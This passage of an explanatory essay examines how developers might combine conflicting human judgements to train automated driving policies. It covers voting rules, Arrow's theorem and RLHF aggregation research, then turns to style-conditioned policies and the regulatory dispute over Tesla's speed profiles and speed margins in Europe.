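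Under pairwise majority, the developer collects several answers to each comparison and fits the reward model only to the majority's answer for each pair. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of many prominent language models do this because they regard the minority's answers as noise. In effect, they use the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win.

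In the example, 60% prefer 40 metres to 60, and 55% prefer 40 metres to 20. When people disagree only about a distance, and each likes a lane change less the further it is from their own ideal, the median ideal wins every such pairwise vote, as the economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s. Pairwise majority therefore favours people in the middle, even if there are few of them. It does not account for how strongly the early group dislikes the result.

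Most manoeuvres vary in more than one respect, and majority preferences can then form a cycle. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist and can pass now, wait, or pass wide in the oncoming lane. One third of assessors rank these options now, wait, wide; another third rank them wait, wide, now; and the last third rank them wide, now, wait. Two thirds then prefer passing now to waiting, two thirds prefer waiting to passing wide, and two thirds prefer passing wide to passing now.

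A reward model gives each option a single number, so it has to break the circle of preferences somewhere. Nash learning from human feedback, a newer method that Halpern and colleagues describe, avoids this by training a policy that no other policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. Here that policy would choose each of the three options a third of the time. A chatbot can vary its answers like this without much harm, but the same variation in a car would make it hard to predict for a cyclist ahead, who needs to know what it is about to do.

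Borda count is the easiest rule to build, since ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting approximates it when the developer samples the pairs evenly. It favours options that most people find tolerable over options that some love and others hate. However, adding a near-copy of one option can change the winner. Suppose 60% of assessors prefer a late lane change to an early one, and the developer adds a slightly jerkier early change that everyone ranks just below the smooth one. With two points for first place and one for second, the smooth early change now earns 140 points per 100 assessors and the late one 120. The early change wins, even though most assessors still prefer the late one.

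Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to options that have many similar alternatives and more to unusual ones. The developer still has to define when two trajectories are similar. Paths 30 centimetres apart may be interchangeable on an empty motorway but not beside a bicycle.

Under the acceptability rule, assessors mark each clip as acceptable or not, as the annotators did for Sun and colleagues' driving segments, and the reward is the predicted share who accept it. This favours widely tolerated driving and suits a developer who mainly wants to avoid complaints. But the result depends on the lowest score that people count as acceptable. In the example, 40 metres wins if that score is 5 or 6. 60 metres wins if it is 7, and also if it is 4, because everyone then accepts 60 metres. Whether assessors are asked "Would you put up with this?" or "Is this good driving?"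 could therefore decide how the car drives.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Every rule so far has a fault, and Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that some fault is unavoidable. His theorem applies to rules that take a ranking from each person and return a ranking for the group. If there are at least three options, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

1. It works for every possible combination of individual rankings and always returns a complete ranking without circles.
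2. If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
3. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
4. No single person's preferences always decide the result.

In the jerky lane change example, Borda breaks the third condition because adding another clip reversed the order of two existing ones. Pairwise majority breaks the first condition when the majority preferences form a cycle, with clip A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

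The theorem doesn't show that all rules are equally bad, or that a fair choice is impossible. With only two options, majority voting meets all the conditions. If everyone's preferences fit along one line, as with distance, and the number of assessors is odd, pairwise majority meets every condition except the requirement to handle all possible sets of rankings. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that, in general, developers who use rankings should relax the third condition. Doing so seems to have little downside in driving, as long as the developer controls which clips are compared.

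Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. A mean score reflects strength of preference as well, and the mean for 40 metres doesn't change when the developer adds a clip at 22 metres unless assessors change their scores. They might, because people who see an alarming clip may score the others more generously.

### Rules that need comparable strengths

Under the mean-score rule, the developer trains a model of each assessor's or each group's scores and rewards the policy with the average predicted score. This rule favours people with strong preferences. In the example, the early group gives 60 metres a 10 and 40 metres a 3, and that gap outweighs the late group's milder preference for 40 metres.

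Comparisons alone can miss this. Halpern and colleagues measure the loss by "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the best possible average reward to the average reward a policy achieves. In our example, pairwise majority gives the assessors an average reward of 5.4 when 7.15 was possible, a ratio of 1.32. Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee when each assessor makes one comparison. That guarantee doesn't ensure a good result in a given scene, though. Nash learning would also choose 40 metres here, because 40 metres wins every pairwise contest.

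Under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views, which a single comparison per person can't do. The time people take to answer also gives some information about how much they care.

The rule averages assessors' scores, and a developer should not average their preferred trajectories instead. If half the assessors would steer left of a ladder in the road and half would steer right, the average path goes over the ladder. Even a drivable average may satisfy nobody. If half want the car to overtake a tractor now and half want it to stay behind, the average path puts the car halfway into the oncoming lane.

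A harder problem is that one person's 10 may not mean as much as another's. Learning rewards from comparisons makes this worse, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards and estimates their size from how consistently someone chooses. A person with mild preferences who always chooses consistently will appear to have very strong ones, and taking the mean will give that person extra influence.

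The worst-off rule needs even more from the numbers. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, build it into training by learning a separate reward $r_g$ for each group $g$ and then choosing the policy

$$\max_\pi \; \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[r_g(\tau)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the base policy. They justify it by the egalitarian principle that society should make its least satisfied members as well off as possible. A minority can't lose merely because it is small, which is the best argument for the rule. Cyclists may be few among the assessors and still have the most to fear from a close pass.

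But the formula compares levels of reward between groups, and Bradley-Terry fitting doesn't determine those levels. Subtracting 2 from every score the late group gives doesn't change its comparisons or the order of the means. But the lowest score for 60 metres falls to 2, so the worst-off rule switches to 40 metres, whose lowest score is 3. The developer has to fix a common zero, for instance by asking everyone to score the same unacceptable clip.

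The formula also protects each group only on average. If the car must always make the same lane change, the rule picks 60 metres. If the policy may vary and the penalty is negligible, the worst-off group does better when the car pulls out at 60 metres 59% of the time, at 40 metres 8% and at 20 metres 33%. Every group's average score is then about 6.1. This is fair in a sense, but other drivers can't predict what the car will do, and a third of the time 55% of the assessors get a lane change they scored at 0.

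A small group with extreme views can also determine the result. Suppose 1% of assessors consider early lane changes timid and give 60, 40 and 20 metres scores of 0, 4 and 10. If the developer treats them as a separate group, the lowest score for 60 metres drops to 0 and the car pulls out at 40 metres instead. If the developer counts them as part of the late group, that group's average for 60 metres stays above 3.9 and the car's choice doesn't change. So whoever draws the boundaries between groups has much of the power that the rule was supposed to take from majorities. *MaxMin-RLHF* does not settle where a driving developer should draw them. *MPO* (2025) treats the max-min objective as a generalisation of a weighted average of rewards, notes that both have practical limits, and proposes mixing preferences after training instead.

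Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, look for the groups in the labels themselves. Their clustering method fits a fixed number of reward models and assigns each assessor to the one that best predicts that assessor's choices. More clusters describe people better but leave less data for each. They also give a family of rules that runs from the worst-off to the best-off:

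$$R_k(\tau)=\frac{1}{k}\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,k\,r_i(\tau)}\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is assessor $i$'s reward and $N$ is the number of assessors. As $k$ approaches zero, the result approaches the mean. It approaches the lowest reward when $k$ is large and negative, and the highest when $k$ is large and positive. In our example, 60 metres scores highest for every $k$ up to about 1.1, and 20 metres scores highest above that. No value of $k$ selects 40 metres, which wins under three of the six rules, so a developer who varies only $k$ will miss a reasonable answer.

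Park and colleagues tested their methods on summaries of Reddit posts. Using 5,373 comparisons from each of five workers, they found that, for one of their two language models, clustered and personalised reward models predicted choices better than a pooled one. Five people are too few to show that the clusters reflect groups in the public. Their test of the aggregation rules combined rewards for accuracy, coverage and coherence, so it doesn't show how well the rules reconcile different people's preferences.

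### How a reward model can break a rule

The calculations above let each lane change have any reward. A real reward model has to score clips that nobody has judged, so it calculates rewards from features such as the gap, the peak braking and the time lost. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features:

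$$r(\tau)=\theta_1 x_1(\tau)+\dots+\theta_d x_d(\tau)$$

Two requirements for a method that combines assessors' judgements are Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. Pareto optimality means that if every assessor prefers one clip to another, the reward must rank the preferred clip higher. Pairwise majority consistency means that if some set of weights produces a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the method must find that ranking. Bradley-Terry fitting can provably violate both, as can every method in a broad family that penalises disagreement with assessors in a similar way.

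The failure of Pareto optimality is more surprising, because Borda count satisfies it. It happens because one set of weights has to fit all comparisons. Suppose everybody prefers lane change X to lane change Y. The weights also have to fit thousands of other comparisons, including many on which people disagree, and the weights that fit best overall may rank Y above X. Ge and colleagues show that keeping only majority answers doesn't help, since any rule that uses only those answers and returns a weighted sum must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference.

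They therefore design a rule that meets both requirements, called "leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality". It ranks the clip that wins the most majority contests as high as the weighted sum allows, then does the same for the clip with the next most wins, and never contradicts a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues report that later work has extended the failure of Pareto optimality to richer reward models, so replacing the weighted sum with a neural network doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality.

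These proofs show that violations can happen but not how common they are. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that produced fewer violations than linear Bradley-Terry fitting on synthetic and real preference data. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that most work in this area treats the options as unstructured, and instead studies options with distances between them. That could suit driving, where a lane change at 38 metres is close to one at 40. The results since 2024 concern language models, synthetic data or pure theory, and no developer appears to have trained a driving policy with any of these rules. As a simple first check, a developer could list the pairs on which all assessors agreed and count how often the reward model ranks them the other way.

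### Assessors who misreport

Conitzer and colleagues point out that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences. An assessor paid by the hour has little reason to lie when judging a lane change, but taxi drivers, residents of a busy street or members of a cycling group might lie if they knew that their answers would affect how the cars around them drive.

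In the example, the middle group would do better under plurality by naming 60 metres as its favourite, because 60 metres would then beat 20 metres by 55% to 45%. Under the mean-score rule, the late group could score 60, 40 and 20 metres at 0, 10 and 10 instead of its honest 4, 6 and 10. The mean for 60 metres would fall to 5.35 and the mean for 40 metres would rise to 7.2, so the group would get a lane change at 40 metres, which it honestly scores at 6, instead of one at 60 metres, which it scores at 4.

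Conitzer and colleagues suggest the median as a defence. If three people would honestly rate something 3, 6 and 6, the first can lower the mean by saying 0 instead, but the median stays at 6. This protection holds when the group is setting a single number, but weakens when medians are used to choose between options. The median scores for 60, 40 and 20 metres are 9, 6 and 0, and if the late group raises its score for 40 metres from 6 to 10, that median rises to 10 and 40 metres wins. Asking each assessor for an ideal distance and taking the median of those works better, because nobody can pull the result towards their own ideal by exaggerating.

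Park and colleagues give an example in which one assessor controls the combined result by exaggerating. All the assessors but one put the probability that the first of two options is better at 20%, and the remaining assessor puts it at 60%. A rule based on the lowest probability given to each option combines these into 33%. If the remaining assessor claims 87% instead, the result becomes 60%, which is that assessor's real estimate.

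Park and colleagues borrow a remedy for dishonest answers from auction theory. Each assessor pays a charge equal to the loss that their answer imposes on the others. They prove that honest answers are then always best for the person giving them, assuming that people care only about the charge and how far the result lies from their own view. They suggest that a government could levy the charge as a tax, or a company could build it into payments. A city seems unlikely to charge pedestrians for having influential opinions about crossings. For driving, it would be simpler to recruit assessors at random and keep them from coordinating their answers.

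### A vote by 1.3 million people

The largest attempt to put voting into a car's decisions is *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* by Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017). They used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 self-selected visitors to the Moral Machine. In each comparison, the visitor chose whom a car with failed brakes should spare. The researchers described each outcome by 23 features, including the number of people, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

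For every voter they estimated a list of weights $\beta_i$, one for each feature, so that an outcome $x$ has the value $\beta_i^\top x$ to that voter. They then averaged the lists:

$$\bar\beta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i$$

In an emergency, the car would choose the available outcome with the highest $\bar\beta^\top x$. Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the models in advance because a car could not evaluate a million of them in time. They intended the vote only for cases where neither engineering nor the law settled what to do.

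Noothigattu and colleagues prove that under their summary model, plurality, Borda, Copeland and many other rules all accept the same winner. The rules agree because the summary represents the public as people who share one set of values and differ only by random noise, so it cannot represent a late group and an early group. The agreement therefore does not show that the choice of rule is unimportant. By averaging the weights, the researchers had in effect chosen the mean-score rule before any vote took place.

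To check how much the summary lost, Noothigattu and colleagues compared its choices with those of a Borda vote among the individual models in 3,000 test cases. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. The test can't show whether the individual models were right, and each voter made only about 14 comparisons, fewer than the 23 weights in each model. In a simulation with 20 features and 30 comparisons per voter, the method found the correct winner only 74.6% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues cite later work on the same data that predicted voters' choices more accurately by assuming that their weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers help to estimate each person's weights.

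*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines the averaging step on its own, assuming that people can report their weights directly. Averaging risks letting the majority win every dispute, as happens in the extreme case where 60% of voters have one list of weights and 40% have exactly the opposite list.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that popular choices aren't ethical merely because an algorithm has combined them. Visitors may have chosen for reasons other than the overall good, so adding up their preferences won't necessarily maximise it. The designers also left out race and ethnicity, which was surely right, but they made that ethical decision without a vote. Noothigattu and colleagues question whether gender and profession should count, and acknowledge that visitors may have been poorly informed or hasty. They expect combining the models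 to cancel out much of the resulting noise, which is reasonable for random errors but not for errors that many visitors share.

A project that allocates donated food in Pittsburgh used a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff as voters. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. A driving developer might learn more from a few dozen informed people who answer many questions than from a million website visitors who answer 14 each.

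### Giving some assessors more weight

Most voting rules treat voters as interchangeable. A developer can instead give assessor $i$ a weight $w_i(o)$ in scene $o$ and use the reward

$$r(\tau,o)=\sum_i w_i(o)\,r_i(\tau,o)$$

The least controversial use of weighting is to correct for recruitment. If the late group makes up 45% of the assessors but only 30% of the city, each of its members should count as two thirds of a person. Once the early group's 40% is also scaled up to 55%, all the rules that use shares give 60 metres. Conitzer and colleagues propose a more elaborate version, in which a model predicts how people with given characteristics would rate an output and the developer combines the predictions for a representative population. Both versions fail when a group has hardly any assessors. If five cyclists among 1,000 assessors stand for 10% of the city, each counts 20 times, and one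 careless cyclist can change the result. The developer must also decide whether the population means residents, road users or people who ride in the cars.

Weighting by exposure to risk reflects the idea that people should have more say in decisions that affect them more. Suppose the early group is mostly people who often have to brake when someone pulls out in front of them. Doubling its weight gives it 57% of the total, enough to get 60 metres under every rule. The weights should change with the scene, because a cyclist has a lot at stake in a close pass and almost nothing in a motorway merge. Exposure is hard to measure, though, and people exposed to risk often bear little of the delay that extra caution causes. A developer could limit this imbalance by weighting delay as well as danger, but would then have to decide how many seconds of delay equal a given risk.

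Expert assessors deserve extra weight on questions that have a right answer. If independent judges are right with probability $p_i$, the best weights for a yes-or-no question are proportional to $\ln\big(p_i/(1-p_i)\big)$. Someone who is right 90% of the time then counts about 5.4 times as much as someone who is right 60% of the time. This rule would suit the question of whether a trajectory leaves enough room to stop. But experts who trained with the same manual are not independent, so ten of them deserve less than ten times the weight of one. The formula also can't be used to decide how much delay courtesy is worth, because there is no agreed $p_i$ for that question.

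### Panels, adjudicators and regulators

Someone has to choose the rule, the groups and the weights. Three kinds of procedure can settle these choices, which no formula can do without further assumptions.

A deliberating panel is a group of people who hear evidence, question experts and discuss a problem before deciding. Conitzer and colleagues point to existing methods for selecting citizens' assemblies that represent a whole population. A panel could ask the early group why it scores 20 metres at 0. If the answer is that a car so close behind feels threatening, some of the late group may change their minds, whereas a calculation can only use their original scores. A panel can also give reasons for outsiders to examine. It can't judge thousands of clips, so it is better suited to general questions, such as the smallest acceptable gap or whether cyclists should form a separate group. Confident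 speakers may dominate the discussion, and a panel of 30 will include few people from any small minority.

Adjudication, which Tang and colleagues used for their road scenes, suits individual disputes about facts. Someone who notices that a trajectory crosses a solid line should be able to overrule nine people who missed it, which averaging doesn't allow. If adjudicators write down their reasons, earlier decisions can guide later ones. Adjudicators should pass disputes about manners to whatever rule or panel the developer has chosen.

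Unlike a developer, a regulator can bind every company at once. If riders prefer assertive cars, a company that programs considerate ones may lose customers, even if everyone would be better off with considerate cars. Requiring the same minimum gap of every company removes that pressure and makes automated cars easier to predict. People can also challenge a regulator through courts and elections, which they can't do with a company's reward model. However, regulators are slow, and companies lobby them. Regulators also can't write a rule for every lane change, so they would do best to set limits where one person's convenience puts another at risk, and leave the choice between a 40-metre and a 60-metre gap to the people who share the road.

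## Separate policies for different people and places

Every aggregation rule leaves some assessors with a lane change they dislike. A developer could avoid choosing a rule by keeping the judgements separate. In the example with three groups, the late group's cars would pull out at 20 metres, the middle group's at 40 and the early group's at 60, and everyone would ride in a car they score at 10. But they would share the road with cars whose settings they didn't choose.

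### Three ways to build it

The simplest way is to train one policy per group, as Wang and colleagues did for their conservative and aggressive assessors. Each policy needs its own labels and safety tests, so the work grows quickly with the number of groups. The developer still has to combine judgements within each group, unless every group is a single person.

A developer can instead train one policy that takes a style label $z$ as an extra input, written $\pi(\tau \mid o, z)$. With three styles, the label is a list of three numbers, such as (1, 0, 0) for aggressive and (0, 0, 1) for conservative. The styles share most of the network, so the policy can use everyone's data to learn to stay on the road. The label could also stand for a city or a country.

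In the third form, the reward is a weighted sum of features, like the one Ge and colleagues studied, but riders set the weights themselves. The features could include time lost, peak braking and delay to others. The developer trains the policy with many sets of weights and gives it the weights as an input, so a rider can change them later without retraining. Lu and colleagues also adjusted weights when they recalibrated between countries, but they fitted theirs to recordings of local drivers.

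Weights allow finer control than labels, but riders may find it hard to tell what a given weight does. Suppose pulling out now saves the rider ten seconds and delays another driver by two. If nothing else counts, the car pulls out as long as one second of the other driver's time counts for less than five seconds of the rider's. Moving the slider that sets this weight from one to four changes nothing here, but moving it from four to six reverses the decision. The slider also lets the rider decide how much the other driver's time is worth.

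### Training an aggressive policy

Li and colleagues, at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, Tsinghua University and two institutions in Shanghai, used their method, TrajHF, to build a policy for one driving style, "aggressive". Labelling styles by hand proved too slow, so they turned to takeovers by human drivers. They sorted the takeovers into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used them to define rules or train models that find similar situations in a large store of driving data. Other rules picked out when the driver began to act, and inspectors checked a random selection. The resulting data set has 4,489 clips of aggressive driving.

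The base policy is a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a four-second trajectory. During tuning it produces eight trajectories for each scene. The reward for a trajectory $\tau$ depends on how close it comes to the recorded aggressive one, $\tau^*$:

$$R(\tau)=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell_{\text{avg}}(\tau,\tau^*)-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell_{\text{end}}(\tau,\tau^*)$$

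The first term measures the gap along the whole trajectory and the second measures the gap at its end. GRPO then compares each trajectory with the other seven:

$$A_k=\frac{R_k-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}$$

If the eight rewards average -2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a trajectory with a reward of -1 gets an advantage of 2, and training makes that trajectory more likely. The imitation term trains the new policy to keep assigning high probability to trajectories from a frozen copy of the base policy. It had a weight of 0.001 in the main experiment.

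The method rewards the policy for copying selected drivers, and people influence it mainly by deciding which drivers count as aggressive. Li and colleagues describe it as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the reward doesn't use anyone's comparisons.

Tuning moved the policy's plans closer to the aggressive recordings, reducing the average error from 1.49 to 1.12 (presumably metres). But the error of the best plan in each set rose from 0.77 to 0.88, because the plans became more alike. Ordinary supervised training on the same clips reduced the average error only to 1.25 and made the policy worse on normal driving.

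Li and colleagues then asked five professional annotators, who regularly label driving styles, to compare plans without knowing which policy made them. The annotators chose the plan that better fitted the required style or declared a tie. They judged the GRPO-tuned policy better than or equal to the base policy in 75.2% of comparisons, compared with 65.3% for the policy with supervised training.

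These percentages are less impressive than they look, because ties count as successes. If the tuned policy had won a quarter of the comparisons, lost a quarter and tied the rest, it and the base policy would each have scored 75%. Li and colleagues don't report the number of ties. They also chose the 199 test clips by hand from scenes where the base policy had clearly departed from the expected style, which gave the tuned policies an advantage. The lower average error is better evidence that the style changed.

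The annotators judged whether a plan was aggressive, not whether they would want to ride in the car. The drivers who took over were in the car, but Li and colleagues don't report whether they were customers or test drivers. Taking over once because the car is too timid also doesn't show that a driver wants an aggressive car on every trip.

In one example that Li and colleagues present as an improvement, the base policy stays behind vulnerable road users, a category that includes pedestrians and cyclists. The tuned policy passes them by moving into the opposite lane, where there is another vehicle. Li and colleagues call this more efficient, and it is more efficient for the rider. They support their safety claim with a high score on the public benchmark NavSim, but that score appears to come from a version without the aggressive tuning.

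### Style labels without riders

*StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, AAAI 2026) used a style label as an input. The team labelled nearly 30,000 scenes, recorded from more than 16 drivers in the United States and Singapore, as aggressive, normal or conservative.

Hao and colleagues gave each scene two provisional labels, which they call objective and subjective. The objective label came from rules about speed, acceleration and distance, adjusted for each type of scene. For the subjective label, they gave a vision-language model the video and asked questions such as whether the car was merging assertively or yielding. The final label was aggressive if either method labelled the scene aggressive, conservative if both labelled it conservative, and normal otherwise. People reviewed borderline cases, but Hao and colleagues don't say how many reviewers there were or what backgrounds they had.

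The result was 14.6% aggressive, 5.5% conservative and 79.8% normal. Hao and colleagues believe this mirrors typical driving, but the fusion rule alone could produce much of the imbalance. If each method wrongly flagged 5% of normal scenes as aggressive and another 5% as conservative, and the two made their mistakes independently, about 10% of normal scenes would end up as aggressive and only 0.25% as conservative.

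Hao and colleagues added the style label to four existing driving models. They scored the models on collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and time to collision, and adjusted the last three measures to suit each scene's labelled style.

| Model | Score without style label | Score with style label |
|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP | 63.72 | 60.02 |
| TransFuser | 78.12 | 81.09 |
| WoTE | 79.56 | 81.38 |
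| DiffusionDrive | 79.33 | 84.10 |

AD-MLP got worse, probably because it has no input about its surroundings and so can't relate a style to a particular scene. DiffusionDrive gained most, but a further test suggests that little of its gain came from having the right style label. When Hao and colleagues gave the style version the same label in every scene, it scored 83.04 with "aggressive", 83.52 with "normal" and 83.90 with "conservative". The correct label therefore added between 0.2 and 1.1 of the 4.8 points gained. The rest may come from the extra layers that process the label, or from training with labels that account for some of the differences between drivers.

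The style versions' plans were also closer to the recorded driving, but this is partly due to the test's design. Hao and colleagues derived each label from how the person drove in that scene, so the label contains information about the trajectory the model has to predict. A style that a rider picks before setting off doesn't contain that information.

Switching DiffusionDrive from the conservative to the aggressive style lowered its collision-avoidance score from 98.23 to 97.38, increasing its shortfall from a perfect 100 by almost half. Other road users don't react in this simulation. On a real road, some might have braked in time, but they would have been braking for a driving style someone else chose.

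Hao and colleagues call the labels driving preferences, although neither the recorded drivers nor any prospective riders said what they preferred. The labels apply to individual clips, so the same driver can be labelled aggressive at one junction and conservative at the next. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that inferring a style from a real user's profile is still an open problem.

### The settings on sale

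Tesla offers named styles in its driver-assistance software, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while a person supervises. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the US owner's manual, describes five "speed profiles" that determine how fast the car drives and how often it changes lanes to maintain its speed:

- Sloth drives under the speed limit.
- Chill uses slower lanes and changes lanes as little as possible.
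- Standard drives at "normal speed" and follows the flow of traffic.
- Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often.
- Mad Max drives faster than Hurry, also with more frequent lane changes.

Sloth is Tesla's default profile, and the car saves a driver's choice for the next trip. The software also uses posted limits, the speed of nearby vehicles and past data from other Teslas, so other owners' driving has some influence under every profile. Tesla doesn't explain in the manual whose idea of "normal" the Standard profile represents.

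Tesla mentions the speed limit only in its description of Sloth and gives no maximum speed for the other four profiles. According to its release notes, as copied in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, a more assertive profile has a higher maximum speed, the car's speed may differ from the limit, and the driver is responsible for the car's speed. Tesla's manual for older cars describes a setting that lets the car exceed the limit by a chosen percentage when it needs to keep up with traffic.

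Independent reports confirm that the newer profiles can exceed the speed limit. In Larry's World's *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, the reviewer found that only the Sloth profile stayed within the limit. TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* reports that another journalist's car reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone on the Standard profile.

The five profiles also bundle choices that people may want to make separately, and drivers can't use them to express a preference that the developer didn't anticipate. With the older setting, a driver could pick a style and cap the speed. Now, someone who wants brisk lane changes at legal speeds has to accept either Sloth's cautious lane choice or a faster profile's speeding.

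### What regulators have allowed

Tesla sells the car with all five profiles in the United States. The Spokesman-Review's *WA trooper pulls over Tesla* reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration said it would investigate Mad Max after Tesla reintroduced it in October 2025, and that the investigation continues. The article also quotes Tesla recommending the mode to anyone "running late", a reason that matters only to the person in the car.

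European regulators have been stricter. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved the system in April 2026 after more than a year and a half of testing. It stressed that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. Just Auto reports that Tesla doesn't offer the named profiles in Europe and provides a speed offset instead. At first, drivers could set the offset as high as 50%, which allowed 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone and gave the car 2.25 times the kinetic energy it would have at the limit.

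Germany made its support for EU-wide approval conditional on a smaller margin over the speed limit. In October 2026 its transport ministry announced an agreement with Tesla that let drivers exceed the limit by up to 10% (Herger, 2026, *Germany Reaches an Agreement with Tesla and Plans to Approve FSD Soon*). The ministry also required a new name for the system. On 3 November RDW announced that it had approved changes that included the name Tesla Assisted Driving. The changes cut the maximum margin from 50% to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026).

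The margin now also returns to zero each time the driver starts the car, as Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) explains. This may matter as much as the cap, because a European driver who wants to speed has to choose to do so again on every trip, while an American owner who once chose Mad Max keeps it until they change it.

### What other people get

The argument for personal styles is that no single style suits every rider. A nervous passenger and a commuter who finds hesitation maddening can each have the style they prefer. There is little reason to object when only the rider feels the difference, such as how softly the car pulls away from an empty junction.

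But most people meet far more cars than they ride in. Suppose the assessors in the three-group example would score a lane change the same whether it was made by their own car or one nearby. With personal settings, 45% of cars pull out at 20 metres, 15% at 40 and 40% at 60. Everyone gives their own car a 10, but the early group gives the cars around it an average of 4.45. Across all three groups, the average score for surrounding cars is 5.7. It would be 7.15 if every car pulled out at 60 metres.

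A gentle setting can burden other drivers too. A reviewer for the Australian site The Driven was stuck behind a bus when an angry driver tailgated him. He switched from Standard to Sloth, which typically drives 5 to 10 km/h below the limit, and called the situation the perfect use for Sloth. The tailgater behaved badly, but anyone else behind them also had to slow down.

Mixed styles could also make cars harder to predict. The merging driver should pull in only if at least 90% of cars make room. If all cars of one model do so, the driver can go. But if owners of 30% of them have chosen a style that doesn't, the driver should wait for every car of that model, including the 70% that would have made room. Human drivers vary too, and people cope by watching for small signs such as a car easing off. Whether they could read automated cars as well would need testing. An outside light could show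 the setting, though owners who chose Mad Max might not want others to know.

Personal styles also depend on people choosing well, and the students in Basu and colleagues' study often misjudged which style was their own. A setting called "drives like me" would therefore disappoint many people. Short trial rides in several styles would help if riders could switch afterwards. They wouldn't help when two robotaxi passengers disagree, so the developer would still need a rule for aggregating preferences.

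Separate policies for different places avoid some of these problems. If every automated car in a city drives the same way, other road users can learn what to expect, and the people who live with the policy can help choose it. But residents still disagree, so the developer has to combine their judgements.

### A common floor

The usual reply to these objections is bounded choice. Every car must meet the same minimum standard, and above it each rider's own preferences determine how the car drives, instead of a reward learned from many assessors. If users set the weights, the developer could fix those on other people's delay and danger and let riders adjust only those on their own comfort and time. In principle, this is better than either a single style or unlimited choice because it gives riders control where their choices affect others least, but someone still has to set the minimum standard.

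In the lane-change example, the developer could allow all three distances, ban 20 metres, or allow only 60. If the developer bans 20 metres, the late group chooses 40.

| Distances allowed | Average score for own car | Average score for other people's cars | Lowest group's score for other people's cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 40 or 20 m | 10 | 5.7 | 4.45 |
| 60 or 40 m | 8.2 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| 60 m only | 7.15 | 7.15 | 4 |

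If a person's own car and other people's cars count equally, unlimited choice has the highest average. If other people's cars count three times as much, a single setting has the highest average. If the developer wants to protect the group that fares worst among other people's cars, the middle option is best. The developer therefore still needs an aggregation rule for the floor, even after avoiding one for the lane change.

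The dispute over Tesla's speed margin is a real example of this. Tesla offered 50%, the Dutch regulator accepted it, and Germany insisted on 10%. Sweden wants no margin and France objects to speeding in towns, according to Lautier, in *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h*. All of them accept that drivers may choose some things and not others, but they disagree about whether drivers may choose to break the speed limit by a few kilometres per hour.

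EU countries will decide the matter by vote, possibly on 15 December 2026, according to the European Transport Safety Council's briefing *Q&A* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the EU's population. Until then, each country can recognise the Dutch approval for its own roads. Ten countries, including the Netherlands, had authorised the system by early November, and Finland followed on 10 November, as EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026) reports.

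National officials cast these votes, which can hide disagreement within a country. Belgium recognised the approval, but Lautier reports that a Belgian pedestrian-safety group found the system speeding on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches it tested.
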